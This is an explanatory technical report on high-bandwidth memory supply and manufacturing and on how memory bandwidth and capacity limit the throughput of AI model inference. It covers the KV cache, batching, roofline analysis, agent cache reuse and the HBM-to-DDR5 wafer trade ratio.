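# High-bandwidth memory supply and the capacity to run AI models

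## What is high-bandwidth memory, and what does it do in an AI chip?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked memory chips that sit right beside a processor and connect to it over a very wide link. SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, and AMD put HBM into graphics processors two years later. HBM is now used mainly in AI accelerators, which are processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Almost every accelerator now coming to market uses HBM in some form, according to Mujtaba's *JEDEC Approves SPHBM4 to Break HBM's Costly Packaging Bottleneck*.

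Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. They also dominate the older and larger business in ordinary computer memory (DRAM), from which HBM grew. More than 20 firms made DRAM in the mid-1990s. By 2024 the top three held over 95% of the market, according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

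A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The model processes and produces text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context is all the text it works from at a given moment: the instructions, any documents, and its output so far.

During inference, HBM holds the model's weights and a stored record of the context (the KV cache, which the next section explains). For each token it writes, the processor reads the weights and the whole cache from HBM, does its arithmetic, and adds an entry for the new token (Patel, Xie and Bennett 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Each running copy of a model therefore takes up space in HBM and, while it is writing, uses some of its bandwidth. Copies on the same accelerator can share one set of weights, but each needs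 its own cache. For a given model and given software, the amount of HBM in the world's data centres thus limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work, whether they answer customers or do research.

### From memory cell to wafer

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of ordinary computers, where they keep the data they are using. It stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor, which holds electric charge. A freshly written capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons, and it leaks, so the chip must read and rewrite its cells as often as about every 32 milliseconds, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". The cells are arranged in a grid. To read a row, the chip turns on all of that row's transistors at once. The charges flow out along the column wires, and an amplifier at the end of each wire turns the faint signal into a 1 or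 a 0.

DRAM is between other types of memory and storage in price and speed. SRAM, the memory on the processor chip itself, is faster but costs at least 100 times as much per byte. Flash storage and hard disks are cheap but too slow for many tasks. The types of DRAM include DDR5 for servers and PCs, LPDDR for phones and laptops, GDDR for gaming graphics, and HBM. Patel and colleagues note that all of them use similar memory cells and differ almost entirely in the surrounding circuits. HBM gets its speed from the way its chips connect to the processor.

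Manufacturers make all these chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. They build hundreds of identical rectangular circuits, called dies, on each wafer, test them, and saw the wafer apart. An ordinary memory maker then packages the dies and ships them, but an HBM maker still has a good deal of work to do. A gigabyte of HBM also uses much more wafer area than a gigabyte of DDR5, as a later section explains.

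### The stack, and the silicon under it

The extra work starts before the wafer is cut into dies. The maker etches narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that run through the chip. The maker then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it down from the back until the ends of the vias show, and adds tiny metal bumps to both faces. The dies can then be stacked, with bumps joining the vias of one layer to those of the next. A stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM dies, and the newest standard allows sixteen. The top die needs no vias because nothing sits above it.

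Until recently, the whole stack had to fit within a height of 720 micrometres, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett. The industry has since raised the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer, because the finished stack has to be level with the processor next to it.

The base die, at the bottom of the stack, holds the circuits that pass data between the DRAM layers and the processor. Manufacturers used to make it on the same kind of production line as the memory above it. For HBM4, the current generation, Samsung switched to a 4-nanometre process of the kind used to make processors, mainly to cut power and save area, as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026) explains. Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 millimetres, about the size of a fingernail. The company hopes eventually to move some of the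 processor's functions into it.

The stack must then be joined to the processor. An HBM3E stack (the generation before HBM4) needs more than 1,000 separate wires to the processor, and a normal circuit board cannot hold wires that close together. So the stacks and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a flat base, often of silicon, with very fine wiring. The leading version of this packaging is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines as the packaging that joins several chips and HBM stacks on a single substrate. JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, has approved SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 with a different base die and fewer pins, which can go on a cheaper, standard substrate.

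HBM also has to sit at the processor's edge. Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that only two of the four edges are available, because the other two carry the chip's external links. With so little room along the edges, the way to fit in more memory is to stack it higher.

Short wires also save energy. According to Ralph Wittig of AMD, in slides published by Stanford (2026), moving one bit takes about 12 picojoules for memory on the circuit board and about 3.5 for HBM. At 10 terabytes a second, that would be about 960 watts for memory on the board and 280 for HBM. He gives a figure of about 0.2 picojoules for memory bonded directly on top of the processor, which is one reason chip designers keep working on that arrangement.

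### Bandwidth and capacity

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from or write to that memory per second. People often confuse the two, but they affect language models in different ways.

A model with 70 GB of weights fits in the memory of either Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator with 80 GB, or Rubin, which has 288 GB and which Nvidia is now bringing into full production. But the H100's memory moves about 3 TB a second and Rubin's moves 19.2 TB, so the H100 can read all the weights about 43 times a second and Rubin about 274 times. If every token takes one full read, these are the most tokens per second that a single reply could reach. Total output can be higher, because real systems serve many users with each read. A model with 200 GB of weights does not fit on one H100, whatever the chip's bandwidth, so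 the operator has to split it over several chips.

Bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 connections, and at 9.6 gigabits a second each they carry about 9,800 gigabits, or 1.2 terabytes, a second. HBM's high bandwidth comes from the number of connections, since the speed of each is unremarkable; Patel, Xie and Bennett call it "mediocre". One HBM die has 256 data connections, compared with 16 on a typical LPDDR chip.

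A taller stack holds more data but is no faster, because the number of connections out of the stack stays the same. Under an older JEDEC standard quoted by TechPowerUp, stacks of 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers all run at the same full bandwidth. To give an accelerator more bandwidth, its designer has to use a faster generation of HBM or fit in more stacks.

### The generations

HBM kept 1,024 connections for a decade and got faster by speeding up each one, as it did from HBM2 through HBM2E and HBM3 to HBM3E. HBM4 doubled the number of connections to 2,048. Its standard, which JEDEC published in April 2025, sets a speed of up to 8 gigabits a second per connection, but manufacturers have exceeded that. Samsung (2026) began mass production in February at 11.7 gigabits a second, and Micron (2026) reports more than 11.

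Samsung (2026) shipped its first samples of HBM4E, the next version, in May, and SK Hynix followed in June, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Memory Breaks New Limits Again* reports. In the table below, the HBM3E figures come from a chip designers' guide by Siemens (2026), and SK Hynix's bandwidth comes from *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026). The HBM2 speed per connection is calculated from the width and the bandwidth.

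| Generation | Connections | Gigabits/s per connection | Bandwidth per stack | DRAM layers | Capacity per stack | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (standard) | 1,024 | 2.4 | up to 307 GB/s | 2–12 | 1–24 GB | TechPowerUp |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | over 1.2 TB/s | 8–12 | 24–36 GB | Siemens |
| HBM4 (standard) | 2,048 | up to 8 | up to 2 TB/s | 4–16 | up to 64 GB | JEDEC |
| HBM4, Samsung | 2,048 | 11.7, up to 13 | up to 3.3 TB/s | 12 | 24–36 GB | Samsung |
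| HBM4, Micron | 2,048 | over 11 | over 2.8 TB/s | 12 | 36 GB | Micron |
| HBM4E samples, Samsung | 2,048 | 14, up to 16 | up to 3.6 TB/s | 12 | 48 GB | Samsung |
| HBM4E samples, SK Hynix | 2,048 | up to 16 | 4 TB/s | 12 | 48 GB | Asia Business Daily, Mujtaba |

The makers' bandwidth figures depend on which data rate they use. Samsung's 3.3 TB/s for HBM4 matches its top speed of 13 gigabits a second per pin; at the 11.7 it calls consistent, the same stack gives 3.0 TB/s. The gap between Samsung's and SK Hynix's figures for HBM4E seems to have the same cause, since 14 gigabits a second gives 3.6 TB/s and 16 gives 4.1. Customers may get neither speed. Tom's Hardware expects the official HBM4E standard to settle at around 12 gigabits a second, or 3.1 TB/s (*Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*, 2026).

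Volume production of HBM4E has no public date yet. Samsung's version passed Nvidia's qualification tests at the end of September, according to Korean press reports relayed in Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*. The reports include no details of contracts or volumes.

### How much HBM an accelerator carries

An accelerator's total memory capacity and bandwidth are the sums across its stacks. In the table below, only the Rubin row comes from the chipmaker's own specification. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives the capacity of Blackwell Ultra (B300), and Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives the bandwidth of AMD's competing chip.

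| Accelerator | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200), per GPU | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 288 GB | – | TweakTown |
| AMD MI455X | – | 19.6 TB/s | Windows Report |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | Nvidia |

From the H100 to Rubin, memory capacity grew 3.6 times and bandwidth 6.4 times. HBM4 gives Rubin more bandwidth than Blackwell Ultra but no more capacity.

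In 2025, Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin. To catch up with AMD, it then raised its target to 22 TB/s and asked the memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard. SemiAnalysis reported that the suppliers were struggling to reach this and predicted that first shipments would be closer to 20 TB/s. The actual figure was 19.2 TB/s. Rubin carries eight stacks, according to Wccftech, so each provides 2.4 TB/s, or roughly 9.4 gigabits a second per connection. That is faster than the standard requires but clearly slower than the 11 or more that Samsung and Micron advertise. Estimates of how much inference a supply of HBM can support should therefore start from the accelerator's specification, because the stack's advertised speed will give too high an answer.

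Large models run across many of these chips. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs, which together hold 20.7 TB of HBM and move about 1,400 TB/s. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB, so it needs at least four Rubin GPUs to hold its weights and even one user's context. Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, was to carry 1,024 GB per GPU in sixteen stacks of sixteen layers. Wccftech reports that Nvidia is cutting the stacks to twelve layers because memory makers cannot yet produce enough good sixteen-layer stacks. At 48 GB per stack, each GPU would then have 768 GB.

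HBM also accounts for much of an accelerator's manufacturing cost. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put its share at half or more for the H100 and 60% or more for Blackwell. These are analysts' estimates, and memory prices have changed since.

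## Why does memory bandwidth limit how fast AI models run?

For each token, a language model does very little arithmetic on the weights and cache it reads from HBM, so the processor has to wait for more data. Operators recover much of the lost time by serving many users at once, and with enough users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit instead of memory bandwidth. Long prompts can shift the limit in either direction.

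### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. The feed-forward network processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into proportions, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions.

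The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system computes them once and keeps them in HBM. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to work through the entire text again for every token it wrote. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

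The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of attention within a layer. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, so its cache takes 131 kilobytes per token. A text of about 4,000 tokens needs 537 MB of cache, and one of about 128,000 tokens needs 17.2 GB, which is more than the model's 16 GB of weights.

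Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the KV cache, and produces the first token of its reply. In decode, it generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. Each decode step makes a full pass through the model and reads the weights and the cache again. Ordinary decoding has to generate tokens in order because each token depends on the one before it.

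Prefill and decode use memory very differently. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so during prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, the processor can load a weight once and do 16,000 operations with it. During decode for a single user, it does only two operations with the weight before it has to load the next one. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

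### Batching

The usual remedy is batching, or running many users' requests through the model together, so that the processor uses each weight it loads for all of them. With 100 users, it does 200 operations per weight loaded instead of two. When one reply ends, serving software now replaces it with a waiting request at the next step.

Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per user, though, because each user has a separate cache. Adding a second user barely changes the amount of weight data read from memory but doubles the amount of cache data. As the batch grows, cache reads come to make up most of the memory traffic. Each user's reply also slows down, because every step involves more work.

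### The roofline rule

Engineers use a simple rule, the roofline, to find out whether memory or arithmetic limits a computation:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Dividing a chip's peak compute by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to move one byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks that do fewer operations per byte than this, and compute limits tasks that do more.

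In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) give figures for a version of Nvidia's H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 1.62 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A workload needs about 610 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach that peak. They measured about four per byte for the attention part of decode in Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights. At that ratio, the memory can support at most 6.4 trillion operations a second, or 0.6% of the chip's peak. With 258 requests in the batch, they measured 5.9 trillion, which is 92% of that limit.

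Attention's ratio of arithmetic to bytes stayed near four with larger batches, longer prompts or longer replies. More context increases the arithmetic and the bytes in the same proportion, so attention remains limited by memory however large the workload. The feed-forward part does benefit from batching, for the reason given above.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a full rack serving Kimi K2.6, an open AI model with a trillion weights. Kimi is a mixture of experts, which means its feed-forward layers are divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. One token therefore uses about 32 billion weights. At half a byte each, all the weights take up 500 GB. The rack is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, whose 72 GPUs together have 13.4 TB of HBM, 576 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak of 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations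 a second. In the calculation, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and the time for each stage is the compute time or the data-moving time, whichever is longer.

Prefill comes out as limited by compute. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user. Reading the 500 GB of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds in total, however many users there are, and writing each user's 280 MB of cache takes 0.0005 milliseconds.

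Decode on its own, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. Reading 500 GB at 576 TB/s takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the rack does this for each of the 1,000 tokens, for a total of 868 milliseconds. It also reads about 265 MiB of cache per user at every step, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole reply. The arithmetic takes only about 0.3 milliseconds per user, less than the cache reads alone.

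A small batch does not need all 500 GB, because a handful of users will not use every expert. Above roughly 100 users, the batch uses almost every expert, so it is fair to assume that all 500 GB are read.

Decode leaves arithmetic units idle and prefill leaves memory idle, so operators overlap them. In chunked prefill, the system cuts new prompts into pieces and slips them into the decode steps of users who are already getting replies. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals. For B users, in milliseconds, Epoch AI gives:

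cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B (compute) and 869 + 0.5 × B (bandwidth)

The two are equal at about 870 users. The table follows the formula at several batch sizes.

| Users on the rack | Compute time | Bandwidth time | Tokens/s, whole rack | Tokens/s, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
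| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to 870 users, each additional user raises the rack's total output and barely slows the others, because one read of the weights serves all of them. Beyond 870, output stays flat and adding users only slows everyone's replies.

The formula uses 0.5 milliseconds per user for decode arithmetic, but the derivation in the post's text gives 0.3. With 0.3, the crossover moves to about 1,090 users and the ceiling to 770,000 tokens a second, so the model can only place the crossover at "around a thousand users".

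Overlapping prefill and decode lets the rack write 667,000 tokens a second. If it ran them one after the other for 870 users, it would spend 870 milliseconds on prefill and 1,300 on decode, and would write only 400,000 tokens a second.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one read of the weights. A transformer can check a run of proposed tokens in parallel, just as it processes a prompt. So a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping the guesses before the first one it rejects. Some versions replace the draft model with prediction layers added to the large model, or copy phrases that have already appeared in the text, which works well for editing code.

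Speculative decoding saves bandwidth but uses more compute, because the large model does full arithmetic even on guesses that it then rejects. Epoch AI assumes that the best implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size. If bandwidth time in the formula above falls to a third, and the wasted arithmetic is ignored, compute becomes the limit at about 220 users instead of 870. The rack's maximum is still 667,000 tokens a second, but it reaches that with a quarter of the users, each of whom gets tokens about four times as fast.

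Measured gains are smaller, and they shrink as the batch grows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants on H100s in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the EAGLE variant made the system 1.73 times as fast for one request at a time but only 1.21 times as fast for 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that, for a coding agent built on Qwen3 8B, the newer EAGLE-3 gave more than 2.5 times the speed at a batch size of one but was slower than plain decoding at batch sizes above 32.

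Those results fit the roofline rule, because a large batch leaves no idle arithmetic capacity for wrong guesses. Both tests used models far smaller than Kimi, so they do not refute the factor of three for a trillion-weight model, but they suggest it is probably too high for a busy rack.

### Long prompts, with and without reuse

Epoch AI describes long-context requests, such as those in software engineering, as "more deeply memory-bound", but its formulas give the opposite result for the requests it models.

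At 8,000 tokens, the prefill arithmetic takes 1 millisecond per user. Passing the tokens through the weights takes about 0.7 milliseconds of that (8,000 tokens times 64 billion operations per token, divided by 720 quadrillion operations a second), and attention takes the other 0.3. If the prompt is 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens, the weight arithmetic grows 16 times, to 11 milliseconds. Attention grows 256 times, to nearly 80 milliseconds, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each one attends to 16 times as many others.

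Prefill then takes about 90 milliseconds of compute per user. The time to read the cache during decode grows only in proportion to prompt length, from 0.5 to about 7 milliseconds. Compute becomes the limit at around ten users, and the rack's maximum throughput drops to about 11,000 tokens a second.

Other figures in the same post are consistent with this. The crossover falls from 869 users at 8,000 tokens to 130 at 25,000. In the post, the world's capacity for 128,000-token requests grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, the same rate as compute, while bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1. This is because the post treats every request as a single turn, according to a footnote, so the rack has to process each prompt from scratch.

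An agent reads a file or runs a test, looks at the result, and calls the model again with the whole history plus a short addition. The operator keeps the KV cache of the history, so it has to prefill only the addition. Engineers call this prefix caching.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) measured how much cached input is reused in about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers, with about 357,000 model calls. In the median call, the model read 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new input tokens and wrote 214. Across all sessions, 95.7% of the input came from the cache, and the model processed about 12.5 new input tokens for every token it wrote.

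The calculation for a 128,000-token context can be repeated with these ratios. All times are per user for generating 1,000 tokens at the hardware's peak speeds.

| Case | New input tokens | Compute time | Cache-reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reused | 128,000 | about 90 ms | about 7 ms |
| Average of the recorded agents | 12,500 | about 12 ms | about 7 ms |
| Median call of the recorded agents | 4,100 | about 6 ms | about 7 ms |
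| Everything reused | 0 | about 3 ms | about 7 ms |

With reuse, compute and memory are close to balanced, but memory becomes the tighter limit when the batch is small because fewer requests share each read of the weights. The average is much more compute-heavy than the median because of cache misses. Most misses happen because the operator deletes the idle cache while a person reads the last answer and thinks about the next request. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a tool result triggered the call and 84.4% when a person did. An agent doing research unattended should therefore be closer to the median row, where memory limits speed at least as much as compute does.

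The developers in this trace were the researchers themselves, an unusual group of users, but DeepSeek's traces of coding tasks have even more reuse. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 157 rounds per task, with contexts of 32,700 tokens and 429 new tokens per round, so the cache covered 98.7% of the input. Agents clearly reuse much of their input, and "memory-bound" is a fair description of their workloads, though not of the single-turn requests in Epoch AI's model.

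### How well the theory matches measurements

These estimates assume peak speeds, which real systems never reach. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs from InferenceX, a public collection by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Nvidia GPUs and Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The uncorrected formulas overestimated speed by a factor of five on average, though by less in the fastest runs. Epoch AI fitted three corrections to the data: the system gets 65% of peak compute, it gets 30% of peak bandwidth, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The extra time alone keeps a user below 200 tokens a second unless the system uses speculative decoding. With the corrections, the estimate for the rack falls from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

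These corrections make memory matter more because they multiply bandwidth time by more than twice as much as compute time. For 8,000-token prompts, the crossover moves from about 870 users to about 4,500. For the average agent in the table, compute time rises from 12 to 18 milliseconds and cache-read time from 7 to 24, so bandwidth is now the limit at any batch size. The request with no reuse is still limited by compute, which takes about 140 milliseconds, compared with 24 for bandwidth.

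However, the 30% was fitted rather than measured directly. It includes the time GPUs spend sending data to each other, which the formulas leave out. The runs with the highest throughput used much less than a full rack, so the figure for 72 GPUs is an extrapolation.

Communication could explain a good part of the loss, because GPUs that share a model have to exchange results repeatedly for every token. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a theoretical study from Nvidia, Kozyrakis (2025) concludes that the delay in each exchange has to be around one microsecond, or extra memory bandwidth is wasted.

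Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that decoding ran far slower than advertised bandwidth would allow, even on a single GPU with a single user. He timed decoding for three models with seven or eight billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For each of the other 44, he calculated a minimum step time by dividing the bytes a step has to read by the advertised bandwidth, then compared it with the median of 30 measured steps.

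Running Qwen 2.5 7B at the shortest context, an L4 reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth and an H100 only 27%. The L4 is a cheap card with ordinary graphics memory that peaks at 300 GB/s, while the H100 has HBM that peaks at 3,350 GB/s. The H100 has about eleven times the L4's bandwidth but decoded only about four times as fast.

Chen's explanation is that the CPU takes the same time to launch each of the many small programs in a decode step whether the GPU is fast or slow. He tested this with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of programs once and then replays it without the CPU. He decided beforehand to reject the explanation if the H100 sped up by less than 15% or the L4 by more. In ten fresh sessions, the H100 became 26% faster, with the step falling from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while the L4 became 3% faster.

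The result supports his explanation but accounts for only part of the gap. At the H100's peak memory bandwidth, a step would take at least about 4.6 milliseconds, so roughly 7 milliseconds of the improved step are still unexplained. The ten sessions also ran somewhat faster than the run that produced the headline figure. Their step times imply that they used about 31% of peak bandwidth before the fix and 39% after it.

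The L4 results include the clearest evidence that bandwidth can be the limit. Chen compressed the model's weights to about a quarter of their size, which cut the bytes per step by nearly the same factor. With software written for that type of chip, the step time fell from 62.3 to 17.4 milliseconds, a 3.6-fold speedup. Two other programs with similarly compressed weights gained only 5% and 38%, so the speedup also depends on the software.

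A fast GPU is used least efficiently when it serves one user at a time, and batching requests uses more of its memory bandwidth. Recasens and colleagues measured memory traffic with Nvidia's hardware counters while vLLM ran Mistral-7B on an H100. In the attention part of decode, traffic was 28% of peak with four requests in the batch, 68% with 34, and 92% with 258. Across decode as a whole, it averaged about 80% of peak, while the matrix units were busy less than 30% of the time. The low figure from Chen is consistent with the high one from Recasens and colleagues because the H100 waits for its software when handling a single small request, but for its memory when handling a large batch.

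Commercial services provide weaker evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' traces, Codex's decode speed fell from about 74 tokens a second at 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 at 185,000, as expected if longer caches take longer to read. But Claude's speed hardly changed until the longest contexts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its batch sizes or hardware.

Whether compute or memory bandwidth is the limit also depends on the speed the operator promises each user. Epoch AI requires only 35 tokens a second per user. At that speed, a rack producing 400,000 tokens a second serves about 11,400 users, well above the corrected crossover of 4,500, so compute is the limit for short prompts. If the operator promised 100 tokens a second without speculative decoding, the same corrected formulas would allow only about 1,260 users, and bandwidth would be the limit. Faster replies need smaller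 batches, which spend a larger share of their time reading weights.

### When capacity is the limit

Memory capacity seldom limits the rack while every user is actively receiving tokens, because the rack reaches other limits first. Kimi compresses its cache to about 35 KB per token. With 500 GB set aside for weights, the rack has room for the caches of about 46,000 users with 8,000 tokens each, or nearly 2,900 with 128,000. In tests by Recasens and colleagues, output also stopped growing well before the caches filled the GPU's memory.

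Agents change this because their caches have to be kept somewhere while the model isn't generating. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model was generating for about 41% of the time it took to answer a request, and tools were running for most of the rest. Including time spent waiting for the human, capped at one hour per pause, lowers the share to 14.5%.

With 128,000 tokens of context, 35 tokens a second per user and the corrected speeds, the same rack has enough bandwidth for roughly 850 users to receive tokens at the same time. Their caches take up about 3.8 TB.

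- If the operator also holds the caches of agents that are waiting for tools, there are about 2,100 sessions and 9.3 TB of cache, which still fits in the 12.9 TB available.
- If it also holds those of agents waiting for people, there are about 5,900 sessions and 26 TB, twice what the rack has.

Models with less compact caches reach the limit sooner. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), a study of coding agents, including two in production at a large cloud provider, reports that reusable context takes up 3 to 134 GB of cache for the model GLM-4.7. The top of that range is nearly half the HBM of a Rubin GPU. The two production agents had more than 27,000 active sessions at their combined peak. GPU compute has also grown much faster than memory capacity. According to Li and colleagues, compute per gigabyte of memory rose about 34 times from Nvidia's V100 to the GB200.

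An operator who runs out of HBM can discard caches and run prefill again when they are needed, but this shifts the shortage from memory capacity to compute. It therefore matters a good deal which caches the operator discards. *CacheWise* (2026) describes software that predicts which caches an agent will need again soon, and reports that coding sessions finished up to 3.5 times as fast.

The operator can also move idle caches to ordinary DRAM or flash storage and load them back when the agent resumes, but then the connection to storage can become the limit, as DeepSeek's engineers found. In the kind of server that Wu and colleagues describe, eight GPUs share one storage link of up to 50 GB/s. When DeepSeek-V3.2 runs agent work, the system has to load about 22 GB of cache for every quadrillion operations, so the link can support only about 2.3 quadrillion operations a second, while eight H100s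 have a peak of nearly 8 quadrillion. The engineers raised throughput by up to 1.87 times on the same GPUs by routing some of the loading through the idle links of the decode servers.

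## Why does HBM take three or more times the wafers of ordinary memory?

The ordinary DRAM that can hold idle caches comes from the same factories as HBM, so a wafer used for one can't be used for the other. A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, because HBM dies hold fewer bits per square millimetre and makers have to scrap more of them.

### The trade ratio

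The industry calls this multiple the trade ratio:

trade ratio = gigabytes a wafer yields as DDR5 ÷ gigabytes it yields as HBM

Most public figures for this ratio come from Micron. In its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Micron put the ratio for HBM3E at about three across the industry when both products use the same process generation. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), it repeated the 3-to-1 figure and said the ratio rises with each later type of HBM. By June 2026 Micron was saying "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026).

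Micron benefits when investors and customers expect memory to stay scarce, so an outside estimate is useful. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights estimates in *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) that HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5.

It is less clear how far the ratio has risen. Micron predicted in 2024 that it would be higher for HBM4 than for HBM3E. In August 2026, Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni still gave a figure of roughly three at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. But he explained that this figure compares HBM3E, the previous generation, with DDR5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). The only number for HBM4 is in *MU (2025 - Q3)*, an automated summary of Micron's June 2025 call with analysts, which puts the ratio above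 three and moving towards four. This is weak evidence, though it agrees with TechInsights. The calculations below use three for HBM3E and a range of three to four for HBM4.

### Where the factor of three comes from

Die area accounts for the largest part of the difference. A DRAM die is divided into banks, blocks of cells that the chip can read independently. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32. HBM gets its bandwidth by running many banks at once, and each bank needs wiring for data and power. This wiring and the vias take up area that stores no data. In return, a single HBM3E die can supply 256 GB a second, compared with about 8 GB a second for a DDR5 die.

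Patel and colleagues give densities of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for DDR4 and 0.16 for HBM3, both older SK Hynix products, so DDR4 holds 1.85 times as many bits as HBM3 in the same area of silicon. They attribute the difference to the vias, while Sreeramaneni also lists data paths and power delivery. Neither says how much each contributes.

Micron makes the base die of its HBM4 itself, so a stack with twelve layers of memory uses thirteen dies from Micron's wafers. If all the dies are the same size, the base die adds about 8% to the wafer area needed.

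HBM also takes more wafers because makers lose more dies in production. A failed bond usually ruins the whole stack, including its good dies. In an example from Patel and colleagues, each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, and the yield for twelve layers is 87%. Makers also lose more HBM dies than DDR5 dies before stacking begins. Patel and colleagues think these earlier losses are the bigger problem, but they publish no figure for them.

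The other factors multiply to about 2.3, so that last loss would have to raise wafer use by another factor of about 1.3 to reach three.

| Cause | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per square millimetre | 1.85 | Measured densities, DDR4 against HBM3 |
| Base die | 1.08 | One extra die for every twelve |
| Failed stacks | 1.15 | Illustrative yield of 87% |
| More bad dies on the wafer | 1.3 | What remains, to reach a total of three |

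A factor of 1.3 would mean, for example, that 90% of DDR5 dies work but only 69% of HBM dies do. This split is a rough estimate because the densities are from older products. If the density gap between DDR5 and HBM3E is wider than a factor of 1.85, the losses must be smaller.

The extra process steps use no additional silicon, but they need machines and cleanroom space. According to Patel and colleagues, the tools for making vias are the main bottleneck when a maker converts a DDR line to HBM. The industry therefore now measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers a month that its via tools can process. In a full factory, those tools also occupy space that could have held equipment for making more wafers. The trade ratio does not include this lost capacity.

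### Wafers for one accelerator and one rack

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Suppose the round edge and the cuts between dies waste a tenth of it. At the DDR4 density above, which has to stand in for DDR5's, the rest holds about 2,350 GB. If 90% of the dies work, the wafer yields about 2,100 GB of ordinary memory. At a trade ratio of three, the same wafer would yield about 700 GB of HBM, and at four, about 530 GB.

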